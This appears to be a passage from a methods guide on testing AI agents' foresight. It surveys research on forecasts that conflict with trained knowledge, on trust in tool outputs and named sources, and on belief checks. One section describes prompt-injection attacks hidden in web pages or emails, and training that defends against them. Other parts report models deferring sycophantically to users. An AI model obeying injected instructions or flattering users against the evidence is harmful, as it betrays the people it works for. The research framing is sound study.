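### How a misreading can pass for impatience

An agent that confuses the two options may think that A has the late payment of 20. It then picks A because it cares about the future, which is the same choice that an agent that doesn't care about the future would make. The matching check reveals this mistake.

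Fontana and colleagues found a similar case in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain from cooperating. Against an opponent that always betrayed it, Llama 2 stopped cooperating within about ten rounds. When its prompt contained the full history, it gradually went back to cooperating, and after round 50 it cooperated every time. But when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, it kept betraying. Someone who saw only the full-history runs might have concluded that the model was forgiving. Fontana and colleagues suggest that it had some preference for cooperation but also had difficulty using a long prompt. The length of the history did not change how the other two models behaved.

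Mistakes in addition can look like discounting. Suppose B pays 2 now and 4 at each of the next five steps, for a total of 22. A patient agent that counts only one of the later payments values B at 6 and picks A, which pays 10. An experimenter who assumes the agent understood the forecast will conclude its discount factor is below about 0.71, because an agent with a higher one would prefer B.

The experimenter can test this by replacing the five payments with a single payment of 20 at the last step. The total stays the same and is easier to add up, but most of the money arrives later. To an agent that discounts later rewards, B is now worth less than before, since

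20γ⁵ < 4(γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)

whenever γ is between 0 and 1. Impatience therefore can't explain a switch from A to B after this change, whereas a mistake in adding up the five payments can.

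## When the forecast contradicts what the model learned in training

An agent may restate a forecast correctly and still not believe it. Suppose an agent runs a shop and can cut the price of a perfume, which would bring in an extra 10 this week. According to the forecast, regular customers will then see the perfume as a cheap one, and the shop will lose 20 in sales five weeks later. But the model learned in training that lower prices usually raise sales, so without the forecast it would expect a further gain of, say, 5. This is a context-memory conflict, because the forecast in the model's context contradicts what it learned in training about the result of an action.

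### Disbelief that looks like impatience

Let q be the probability that the agent gives to the forecast being right. A perfectly patient agent then values the price cut at

10 − 20q + 5(1 − q) = 15 − 25q,

so it cuts the price whenever q is below 0.6. An experimenter who assumes that the agent believed the forecast will reason that 10 must have outweighed 20γ⁵, and will conclude that the discount factor is below about 0.87. In fact the agent may have counted the later loss at its full value and simply thought it unlikely.

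Such doubt can be reasonable. Suppose that forecasts of this kind are right 90% of the time, and that the agent initially saw a 5% chance that the cut would hurt later sales. By Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, q becomes

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32,

and the agent still cuts the price. If it had started at 50%, q would be 0.9 and it would leave the price alone. With these payoffs, any starting probability below about 14% is too low for the forecast to change a patient agent's choice.

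A conflict between the forecast and training can also make an agent appear to use the forecast well when it doesn't. An agent that can't resolve the conflict may leave the price alone because that seems safer, and a patient agent that followed the forecast would do the same. The experimenter can detect this by starting the shop at the low price, so that the forecast favours a change. An agent that ignores every forecast also appears to use them well in the reversed condition, where the price cut does raise later sales.

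A belief check helps tell these cases apart. The experimenter asks the agent, in a copy of the conversation, what it expects sales to be five weeks after a cut. An agent that can restate the forecast loss of 20 but itself expects a gain of 5 has understood the forecast and rejected it.

### An early disagreement about stubbornness

Research on these conflicts began with factual questions. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained models to answer questions from a passage, then swapped the answer in the passage for another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 instead of on Germany. They looked only at questions the model had answered correctly before the swap. A model trained on search queries still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, and one trained on questions about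 news articles did so up to 75%. Larger models kept the original answer more often.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, got the opposite result with fluent passages. They asked each of eight models for its own answer, then had ChatGPT write a passage from scratch supporting a different one. Given two such passages and nothing else, GPT-4 kept its own answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it took a side, and ChatGPT in 3.7%. These figures are for PopQA, a set of questions about facts such as who produced a film.

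The two studies used very different models, and those of Longpre and colleagues had just been trained on some of the answers that the altered passages contradicted. But when Xie and colleagues tried the older method of swapping names on their own models, the models mostly kept their answers. The quality of the text therefore explains much of the disagreement between the studies. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument contradicts itself, which can lead the model to disregard it. A forecast of falling sales would have the same problem if the prompt described the shop's customers as bargain hunters.

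The models were more likely to keep their answers when the prompt included text supporting them. When GPT-4 received one passage supporting its answer and one contradicting it, it kept its answer 65.4% of the time. A shop manual that recommends discounts could similarly reinforce what the agent learned in training, so the experimenter should check the rest of the prompt for such remarks.

Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases where a model had resisted a fluent passage. Most involved common sense that was hard to override, or passages that didn't directly contradict the model's answer. The idea that lower prices raise sales is closer to common sense than the name of a film's producer, so agents may resist the perfume forecast more than these averages suggest.

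### The same conflict in five tasks

Sun and colleagues asked whether the effect of a conflict depends on what the model has to do with the text. They started with questions that had two documented answers, each backed by a passage. To find out which answer a model believed, they asked it whether each answer was correct, using several phrasings, and kept the question only if the model always accepted one answer and rejected the other. This filter reduces but does not eliminate the risk that a model merely agreed with whatever the question suggested.

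Each question then came with one of three kinds of passage. The first supported the model's answer. The second contradicted it plausibly, by supporting the other documented answer. The third was a version that GPT-4o had rewritten to contradict the model's answer implausibly. If a model answered that boulders from an asteroid impact had carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible passage might attribute them to the pull of Mars, and an implausible one to a dance party.

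The researchers built five tasks from this material and tested six models, of which GPT-5.2 was the most capable.

| Task | What the model had to do | Effect of a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | Extract the sentence that answers the question | Little or none |
| Passage only | Answer from the passage and ignore its own beliefs | All models did worse; GPT-5.2 lost about 31 points with an implausible passage |
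| Own knowledge only | Ignore the passage | GPT-5.2 fell from 89.2% to 33.7% with a plausible passage, and to 71.8% with an implausible one |
| Both sources | Give its own answer and the passage's | All models did worse |
| Two passages | Report both answers from two conflicting passages | GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 when the contradiction was plausible and 66.6 when it was implausible |

GPT-5.2 sometimes fell back on what it had learned in training when told to rely on the passage, and it often adopted a plausible passage's answer when told to ignore the passage and use its training. The fall to 33.7% is a failure to follow the instruction, but changing its answer may have been a reasonable response to new information, because the plausible passages supported answers that the source collections also treated as acceptable.

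Asking an agent to restate a forecast resembles the copying task, which conflict hardly affected, so a correct restatement is no sign of belief.

Adding an explanation made contradictory passages more persuasive. When a plausible passage also gave reasons for its answer, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 47.2% to 57.4% in the passage-only task and fell from 48.5% to 28.1% when it was supposed to use its own knowledge. Repeating the original passage until it was about as long also made the model rely on it more, but lowered accuracy less in the own-knowledge task. An experimenter who adds a reason to the forecast, such as the customers' view of cheap perfume, will probably get more agents to believe it. The forecasts for the other options then need reasons of similar length.

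Sun and colleagues found that this conflict also affects models used as graders. GPT-4o's task was to compare answers with a reference answer, but it marked an answer about toothache wrong because the remedies were dangerous, even though the answer matched the passage. In a sample of 50 answers, GPT-4o agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other. If a model grades the comprehension checks, it may mark a correct restatement wrong because it doesn't believe the forecast either. A short program that compares the numbers in the restatement with those in the forecast avoids this problem.

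### Asking for a prediction first

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because only some of them made the model's own answer part of the conversation. Jeripity Venkata paired each of 450 PopQA questions with a false sentence, such as one giving the wrong name for a film's director. In one condition, the model saw only the false sentence followed by the question. In another, it first answered the question unaided and saw the false sentence in the next turn. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. Its last column comes from a separate experiment with 100 questions, where the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

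| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When the prompt told the models to use only the document, all five adopted the false answer every time.

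Models were more likely to stick to well-known facts than obscure ones. After giving its own answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false sentence for 95.3% of the most obscure subjects and 71.7% of the best known. When Claude saw the sentence alone, how well known the subject was made almost no difference, so its knowledge affected the outcome mainly when it had stated it first.

Part of the drop may come from the opening words of the follow-up message, "New source disagrees", which point out the conflict and may prompt the model to defend its earlier answer. Those words did not appear when the sentence came alone. In a third version, a single message reminded Claude of its earlier answer without that opening, and Claude accepted the false sentence 94.2% of the time. The experiment can't separate the effect of the opening words from the effect of having the answer in an earlier turn. Claude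 also answered only 52% of the questions correctly without help, so on many of them it had no correct knowledge to defend.

In a test of foresight, the experimenter should avoid asking the agent for its own prediction in the conversation where it will receive the forecast. If first asked what a price cut will do, the agent will probably answer that sales will rise, and may then hold to that answer. If the effect were as large as it was for Claude, the agent would appear to ignore the later loss in about 14 more runs out of 100. The prediction is still useful because it shows whether the forecast conflicts with what the agent expects. The experimenter can get it from a separate copy of the agent that never sees the forecast.

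Agents also commit to predictions without being asked. Several steps before the forecast arrives, an agent that plans aloud may write that discounts will bring customers back. It is safest to supply the forecast at the start, before the agent has a plan. If it has to come later, the experimenter can assign runs to the forecast or the placebo at that point and report results separately for agents that had already written a prediction. This split is fair because neither the forecast nor the placebo can have affected what the agent wrote before reading it.

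The wording of the question also affects how often a model relies on its trained knowledge. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models of up to 32 billion parameters a false statement about a country's capital and varied how they asked for the capital. Replacing an ordinary question with a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of", changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on its trained knowledge by 95 percentage points. Few agents receive prompts like that, but the size of the effect is a good reason to keep the final question identical in every condition.

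Unrelated text between the false statement and the question had no consistent effect. In Pythia-2.8B, an older model, 128 tokens about plant cells raised agreement with the false statement from 29% to 93%. In some newer models, the same filler lowered agreement by up to 39 percentage points. A coherent passage supporting the false statement raised agreement in every model. The shifts caused by unrelated text are another reason to put the placebo exactly where the forecast would go.

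### What happens inside the model

Some researchers have looked for the conflict in the model's internal workings. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to the current one. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) reports that some heads in later layers promote the answer given in the context, while others promote the answer learned in training. Removing the heads that promote one answer shifted models towards the other. According to the paper, these heads may have other functions, so removing them could damage other abilities.

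Later work found that the heads' roles can change with the context. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b, a small model, while it answered questions about capital cities. When the context was a single sentence giving a false capital, switching off any of four heads made the model more likely to repeat it. When a full, coherent paragraph supported the false capital, switching off two of those heads made the model less likely to give that answer.

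The effects of switching off individual heads did not simply add up. In the coherent paragraphs, the probability of the remembered answer rose from 0.03 to 0.24 when Li and colleagues switched off the three most effective heads, but only to 0.14 when they switched off the top ten. They suggest that changing an earlier part of the network alters the input to later heads, and so what those heads do.

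Fouilhé and colleagues converted the output of each layer into probabilities for the next word. The probabilities of the false capital and the remembered one differed clearly only in the second half of the network. This is some evidence about where a preference becomes readable, but the answers were only a word or two long. An agent that reasons for several paragraphs about a price cut may choose between the forecast and its training in its written reasoning. For now, an experimenter who wants to know whether an agent accepted a forecast will learn more from a belief check than from its attention heads.

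### From facts to the results of actions

A forecast about an action could be harder for a model to accept than a false single fact, because it can contradict a general rule with many examples behind it. A forecast that a price cut will lower sales does this, whereas a false name for a film's director affects little else that the model learned. But the forecast could also be easier to accept, because the model has learned that such rules have exceptions, such as luxury goods. This makes the forecast a plausible contradiction, the kind that influenced GPT-5.2 most.

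In the closest test, *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the premise that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about a further effect. When the premise agreed with what the models had learned in training, accuracy was 90% to 100%. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy named Timmy to eat vegetables, accuracy without further training was 60% to 75%. When it contradicted what they had learned, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than guessing.

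These results may exaggerate the difficulty for agents. One question asked the model to assume that heavy rain makes deserts expand, then say whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. A model that answered no may have been describing the real world, which is a fair way to read the question. To answer yes, it had to combine the premise with a remembered fact about cacti. An agent doesn't need to make this kind of inference when the forecast gives the reward at each step, which is another reason to state the loss of 20 and not only the change in customers' opinions.

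Models can also rely too much on a reported outcome. In Lee, Yun and colleagues' *EconCausal* (2025), 19 models predicted whether published economic studies had found a positive, negative, mixed or insignificant effect. In one task, they first saw the result of a related study from another setting. When the two studies disagreed, as they did in about 124 of 415 pairs, average accuracy was 44.3%, 11.5 points lower than without the related result. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still got 80.6% of these pairs right. An agent might similarly apply a forecast about perfume to soap, so each forecast should name the product and shop it covers.

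Wrong expectations about what actions will do can make an agent fail at its tasks. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tests its predictions against what happens and keeps the rules that prove accurate. In the simulated household ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a success rate of 66.4% with the learned rules and 42.5% without them. But a program applied the rules, by changing the predicted results of actions and ruling some actions out. The language model did not have to accept a surprising rule as text, so the improvement is not evidence that it would.

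An agent may also ignore information for reasons unrelated to belief. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. In over 90% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7% of attempts. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and seldom change their strategy because of a surprise. Some agents may have considered the command cheating. Because the agents had no trained knowledge that contradicted the documentation, an ignored forecast is weak evidence of a conflict with training unless the belief check also finds one.

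None of these experiments gave an agent a forecast that contradicted its own prediction and then counted its choices. The figures from single facts therefore indicate what can go wrong, but they are a poor estimate of how often an agent will reject a forecast. That rate will also depend on the forecast's source, including whether it came from a tool.

### Settings with invented rules

The simplest remedy is to use a setting the model has no expectations about. The perfume can be called a "velk", and cutting its price can be called "polishing" it. If polishing brings in 10 now and loses 20 five steps later, nothing the model learned about shops contradicts the forecast. In the earlier calculation, the agent would then start by giving the predicted outcome a probability near 50% instead of 5%, and a forecast that is right 90% of the time would be enough for the agent to accept it.

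Changing the rules of familiar things has the opposite effect. In *Mars*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2024) altered a survival game so that, for instance, cows might attack and lava might not be hot. Every method they tested, including agents built on GPT-4, did worse in the altered worlds than in the normal game. The agents had to discover the new rules themselves, so the result doesn't show how they would respond to being told the rules. But such worlds are useful for deliberately creating a conflict between the forecast and the model's training, and the experimenter can use familiar and invented settings side by side.

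| Setting | What the model expects later | True forecast | Patient agent that uses the forecast | Patient agent that uses only trained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfume, forecast agrees | Gain of 5 | Gain of 5 | Cuts the price | Cuts the price |
| Perfume, forecast conflicts | Gain of 5 | Loss of 20 | Leaves it alone | Cuts the price |
| Velk | Nothing in particular | Loss of 20 | Leaves it unpolished | Could do either |

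If agents use the forecast for the velk but ignore it for the perfume, and the payments, timing and wording match, the likely reason is that the perfume forecast contradicts what they learned in training. If they ignore both forecasts, disbelief based on trained knowledge is a much less likely explanation.

An invented world still has to be playable, so Tang and colleagues gave agents a way to regain every resource they can lose, and used a search program to confirm that each goal is reachable. As in any test of foresight, every version of the prompt also has to contain the rules that lead to the later loss. In the perfume example, that includes a rule about customers who dislike price cuts. This rule already contradicts what the model learned in training, so the conflict may affect the agent's choices even without a forecast.

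An agent can form wrong expectations even in an unfamiliar setting. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) studied play in ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games whose rules the player has to work out. In 119 successful runs, language models accepted 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, or about five per run, and later corrected 451 of them, though the share corrected may be lower in failed runs. The experimenter should therefore ask fresh copies of the agent, without giving them the forecast, what polishing a velk will lead to. If nearly all of them predict a gain, the invented words or rules have themselves created an expectation.

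The main drawback of an invented world is that it is less realistic. In Gu, Bhat and colleagues' *SynthWorlds* (2025), models answered questions and moved between linked pages in two worlds with the same structure. One world used real names and the other used invented ones, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Models did better with the real names, and the gap persisted when they could read documents containing the facts. An agent may therefore fail in an invented world because the task is too hard or because it lacks knowledge that usually helps it. An agent that chooses badly with velks might manage a real shop well, and one that accepts a forecast about velks might reject the same forecast about perfume.

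Researchers can also control a model's expectations by writing all the text it first trains on, as in the puzzle world described in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026). In that text, each obstacle has a usual tool, such as a key for a chest, which works 80% of the time. The researchers can calculate that when the rules may have changed, an ideal agent would try the key twice and then switch to a hammer. In a test of foresight, the same control would let an experimenter calculate how strongly an agent should doubt a surprising forecast and compare that with its choice. This method requires training a model from scratch, so it can't be used to test the commercial models that most agents run on.

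## Whether the agent trusts the forecast

An agent may disbelieve a forecast because it doubts the source, even if the forecast is consistent with everything the model learned in training. It may also believe the forecast only in part, or more than it should. Any of these can change the choice between A and B, so the experimenter needs to measure how much the forecast changes the agent's expectations. The size of that change will depend partly on where the forecast appears in the prompt and whom the prompt names as its source.

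### Measuring how much of the forecast the agent accepts

A belief check can put a number on acceptance. The experimenter asks, "On average, how much do you expect B to pay after five steps?" Some copies of the agent answer without having seen the forecast and others answer after reading it. The weight that the agent gives to the forecast is

weight = (after − before) / (supplied − before).

If an agent expected 40, reads a forecast of 100 and then expects 85, its expectation has moved 45 of a possible 60, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the agent ignored the forecast, and 1 means it accepted the forecast completely.

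Suppose an agent expected B's later payment to be 5 and then reads that it will be 20. With a weight of w, it now expects 5 + 15w. Even with no discounting, it switches to B only if

2 + 5 + 15w > 10,

which means that w has to exceed 0.2. An agent that had overlooked the later payment altogether starts from 0 and needs a weight above 0.4.

Partial belief in the forecast and discounting both lower the value the agent places on B. An agent that expected 5 before the forecast and gives the forecast a weight of 0.5 now expects 12.5. If its discount factor is 0.9, it values B at about 9.4 and stays with A. An experimenter who assumes full belief will wrongly infer that the discount factor is below 0.83.

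The formula is unreliable when the agent already expected an amount close to the forecast, because a small change in its answer then changes the weight a lot. If it expected 18 and the forecast is 20, an answer of 19 gives a weight of 0.5 and an answer of 20 gives a weight of 1. Averaging the answers from many copies before dividing makes the estimate more reliable, as does using payments far from what the agent expects.

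*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) used separate calls in the same way to measure how one new sentence changes a model's probability estimate. When the sentence began "Here is something else you learned", estimates moved an average of 16 to 29 points in the expected direction across 15 model set-ups. When it began "Someone said that", they moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15. The wording that introduces a forecast can therefore change how much weight an agent gives it, even if the numbers stay the same.

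Extreme starting answers were also a problem for Jhang, because a model that begins at 100% can't move any higher. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made extreme answers less common, but in some set-ups it made the measured movement much smaller. Asking for an amount, as in the question about B, avoids the 100% limit.

### System instructions, user messages and tool outputs

A forecast can reach the agent in a user message, in the output of a tool the agent has called, or in the system instructions written by whoever sets up the agent. This choice usually also affects where the forecast appears. System instructions come before the question, while a tool output often comes just before the agent's next action.

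Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated the effect of a note's position from that of its channel (system instructions or user message) by moving the same note around a prompt. The note named a wrong answer to an exam question that Qwen3.5-27B almost never missed without the note. A note that only named the answer produced an error rate of 10.9% at the end of the system instructions and 21.7% after the answer options in the user message. When the note also argued for the wrong answer, the error rate was higher with the note before the question (67.2%) than after the options (40.4%). Moving a note from the end of the system instructions to the start of the user message, which keeps it just before the question, changed the error rate by only a few percentage points.

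A forecast that only lists payments, with no argument, is more like the bare note, so it may have the most influence when placed just after the options. This is a guess based on one model's responses to false claims about exam questions, so it is safer to keep the forecast in the same position throughout a study.

Tool outputs can seem to have special authority. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, asked Claude Opus 5 for the code assigned to an invented item, and planted a wrong code in the conversation. The model gave the wrong code in 14 of 24 runs when it appeared in a tool output, but in none of 22 when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. In a repeat four days later, the figures were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24.

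The advantage disappeared in a third experiment, where the user message announced two records in advance and told the model to inspect both. One record was a tool output and the other ordinary text in the same message. Claude adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 runs when the tool output contained it, and in all 60 when the text did. The third experiment changed several other things, so the announcement may not explain the whole difference. Mentioning the forecast in the task instructions is still an easy precaution. The drop from 14 to 7 in an unchanged set-up is a good reason to run all conditions during the same period, in mixed order.

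### When a tool contradicts the model

*MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell when to believe a tool, using 542 factual questions with checked answers. Each model first gave its best guess without a tool, then answered again with a tool output that the researchers had made right or wrong. Because the researchers knew which source was right, they could distinguish sensible trust from blind trust.

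| Model | Followed a correct tool output when its own answer was wrong | Kept its correct answer when the tool output was wrong | Repeated a wrong tool output when its own answer was also wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.1% | 17.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 86.3% | 9.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.8% | 6.5% | 86.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 86.0% | 10.9% | 78.4% |
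| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 96% | 21% | 85% |

The four small models mostly followed the tool whether it was right or wrong, and the one larger model did much the same. Agents like these would probably accept most forecasts that come from a tool, so their acceptance would be poor evidence that they had checked the forecast against the rules of the task.

Some models followed the same value less often when it came in a passage that looked like a retrieved document. Qwen repeated wrong values 35 points less often and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 11 points less often, but both also followed correct values less often. Removing the statement that the tool could not be called again, which is unrelated to reliability, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow correct outputs 9.3 points less often.

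Two annotators read 120 responses that models gave to wrong tool outputs and found no mention of the conflict. An agent's explanation of its choice may therefore not show whether it doubted the forecast, which is another reason to run the belief check.

Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025), in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, seem to have found the opposite in small models. They had seven models answer questions once from memory and once with a tool. The two answers conflicted on 14.1% of questions for GPT-4o and 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. When asked to resolve a conflict, GPT-4o wrongly chose the tool's answer in 41.7% of cases and its answer from memory in 41.9%, while the three smallest models almost never wrongly chose the tool's answer.

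These preference figures are doubtful. For six of the seven models, the two figures add up exactly to the share of questions on which memory and tool agreed. For GPT-4o, 41.7 and 41.9 add up to 83.6, and that share was 83.6%. Error rates measured only on questions where memory and tool disagreed would have no reason to add up to that number. The conflict rates are easier to interpret, but some conflicts may have arisen because the model used the tool incorrectly. *MemToC* is a better guide to whether an agent will trust supplied consequences, because in both cases the experimenter controls what the model receives.

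### Training against hidden instructions

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, an email or other content that an agent reads through a tool. Developers can train models to resist these instructions, and this training might also make an agent doubt a forecast it gets from a tool.

The closest evidence suggests that it mainly affects how models treat guidance, and has much less effect on how they treat facts. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026) reports that models trained with two existing methods still used information in tool outputs but became reluctant to follow directions in them. In one example, a user asked for a password change and told the agent to finish the task by itself. The original model looked up the verification code and completed the change, while the trained model stopped and asked the user for the code. *RAISED* suggests that the training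 constantly discourages models from following directions in tool outputs and seldom rewards them for following legitimate ones. The paper supports this with examples but does not measure how often it happens.

If this pattern holds for forecasts, the training should reduce the effect of "B pays 20 after five steps" less than that of "Choose B". However, an agent might believe the forecast and still hesitate to change its plan because the information came from a tool. The belief check would show a weight near 1, but the agent would still choose A, and the experimenter might mistake this for a short-horizon preference. To rule this out, the experimenter can put the same forecast in a user message in some runs. If the agent switches to B in those runs, it evidently cares enough about the later payment.

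Other studies found that training models to resist attacks does broader damage. In *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), 97% to 98% of the original models' first actions were valid, compared with 23% to 54% for the trained models. The agents had not yet seen any tool output, so distrust of tools can't explain the drop. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that trained models often refused the second of two harmless tasks because it came second. Adding a single word common in attacks raised refusals by 40% to 50%. A forecast without commands or warnings is less likely to trigger this reaction.

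None of these three studies measured whether the trained models gave less weight to facts. Varlamov and colleagues came closer, but they trained models to resist wrong tool outputs, not hidden instructions. With one training method, Mistral kept its correct answers 41.8 points more often but followed correct tool outputs 27.6 points less often. The same method improved both figures for Gemma. So training a model to resist wrong tool outputs can, but doesn't always, make it distrust correct ones.

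### Naming a source

Models also respond to the source named for a claim. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting information about an invented person, place or product, then measured how naming the sources changed the models' answers. Government agencies had the most influence, followed by newspapers, and then by individual people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual.

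When the same social media user's table appeared twice, every model favoured it over the government's, reversing the original ranking, and preferences shifted by 30 points on average. When a single table was attributed to two users, the average shift was only 6 points, so the models responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped but usually didn't restore the original ranking. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so an agent that reasons before acting might do better.

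A forecast should therefore appear only once. The agent could give extra weight to a breakdown that a log mentions on three separate lines, or to results that appear in both a table and a summary of it.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested four newer models by attributing wrong answers to different sources. Experts and reference works persuaded the models far more often than the user did, and the user was somewhat more persuasive than an unnamed third party. Tool outputs were particularly persuasive, but for most of the models, a user's statement that a tool had returned the answer worked nearly as well as a real output.

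An experimenter can use this honestly by saying how the forecast was made, for example, "These payments come from running each option in a copy of the task." The placebo then needs the same introduction.

The size of these effects varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 missed many useful corrections. Telling models not to defer to the user also made them less likely to accept suggestions from trustworthy sources. An experimenter who adds such an instruction to prevent flattery may therefore also cause the agent to give the forecast less weight.

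### Trusting a forecast too much

Complete trust does no harm if the forecast comes from the true environment, but it can reverse the test's conclusion if the forecast comes from a simulator. Suppose B's later payment is really 5, and the agent works this out and correctly picks A. If the simulator wrongly predicts 20 and the agent believes it, the agent switches to B. An experimenter who also believes the simulator will conclude that the agent had limited foresight, even though the agent's own forecast was more accurate.

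Agents can defer too readily to a prediction. In *When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026), agents built on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters repeated a prediction tool's answer at least 96% of the time, even though better alternatives were sometimes available. When those alternatives were good, the more capable agent lost more by repeating the tool's answer.

Models may also follow claims they can recognise as false. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, asked models to judge proposed answers and, in separate trials, to solve the same problems with those answers supplied. On logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected as judges. An agent that gives the forecast little weight in the belief check may therefore still follow it when choosing.

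Kawada and Kellis also found that a model is more easily persuaded of an answer it already considers likely, so its trust in a source depends on what the source says. A weight measured for a payment of 20 may not apply to a payment of 5. The experimenter should repeat the belief check in the reversed condition and for any other payments in the study.

The right weight is often well below 1. Suppose the rules leave the agent 90% sure that B's later payment is 5 and 10% sure that it is 20, so it expects 6.5. A forecaster that is right 80% of the time, and names the other amount when it is wrong, then predicts 20. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the payment is 20 rises to

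(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.31,

and the agent should now expect about 9.6. That is a weight of only 0.23. A patient agent should still switch to B, but an agent that reports an expectation of 20 trusts the forecast too much. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (2025) found errors in this direction. When advice contradicted a model's first answer and the model could no longer see that answer, its confidence changed 2.58 times as much as Bayes's rule warranted.

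To test for excessive trust, the experimenter can run a separate set of trials in which some forecasts contradict the stated payment rules. The prompt should include the true error rate of the forecasts. An agent that trusts every forecast will follow the false ones instead of checking them against the rules and rejecting them. These trials should run in new conversations so that the false forecasts don't affect the main test.

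A general warning that forecasts may be wrong is a poor remedy. With such a warning in *MemToC*, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct kept its correct answers 13 points more often but followed correct tool outputs 7 points less often. Giving the agent a way to check may work better. When Bronder provided a reliable checking tool, Claude Opus 5 used it in all 144 runs and gave the right code every time.

### Showing a record of accurate forecasts

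If an agent gives a true forecast too little weight, the experimenter can show it how earlier forecasts turned out. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy rate for it (20%, 50% or 90%). A list of past forecasts and results is more informative than a stated rate because the agent can count the successes itself. An entry might read, "Forecast: C pays 4 now and 9 after three steps. Result: C paid 4, then 9."

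Models can learn from past interactions which source is most reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models picked the most reliable of four peers more than 90% of the time on one set of exam questions. On harder questions, two small models picked correctly 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The number of entries needed depends on how unlikely the forecast seems. In the perfume example, the agent initially saw a 5% chance that a price cut would hurt later sales, and it needed to reach 60% before leaving the price alone. That requires a forecaster with an accuracy above about 96.6%. If the agent begins with no opinion about the forecaster, so that every accuracy rate seems equally likely, then after n correct forecasts and no errors it should put the chance that the next one is right at

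(n + 1) / (n + 2).

The agent would need 28 correct forecasts to pass 96.6%. For the invented velk, where the agent starts near 50%, one correct forecast would be enough in principle. Real models don't follow Bayes's rule this closely, so the experimenter should try several lengths in a pilot and run the belief check on each.

The record has to be genuine, with any errors left in. It should cover different decisions from the one in the test, and the early and late options should each turn out better about half the time. Otherwise the agent could learn from the record that waiting usually turns out better, and pick B without using the forecast. Every condition needs the same record, including the placebo and the prompt with no forecast, because the agent also learns from past results how the environment works.

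An agent can learn from a record and still act on it badly. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, had seven models decide when to rely on, check or help an unreliable partner, and computed the best choice at every step. In 36 pairs of cases that differed in the evidence about the partner, Claude Sonnet 5 always changed or kept its choice as the evidence required. But it made the best choice in both cases in only 86.1% of the pairs. In the rest, it often paid for more protection than it needed. It also bought a test of the partner in 29 of 32 situations where testing cost more than it was worth. GPT-5.6 Sol did much better, making the best choice at all three steps in 314 of 324 scenarios. If the agent in a foresight test can pay to check the forecast, the experimenter should count those payments separately, because an agent that overspends on checking may earn less even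 when it picks B.

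## How wording and hints about the wanted answer change the choice

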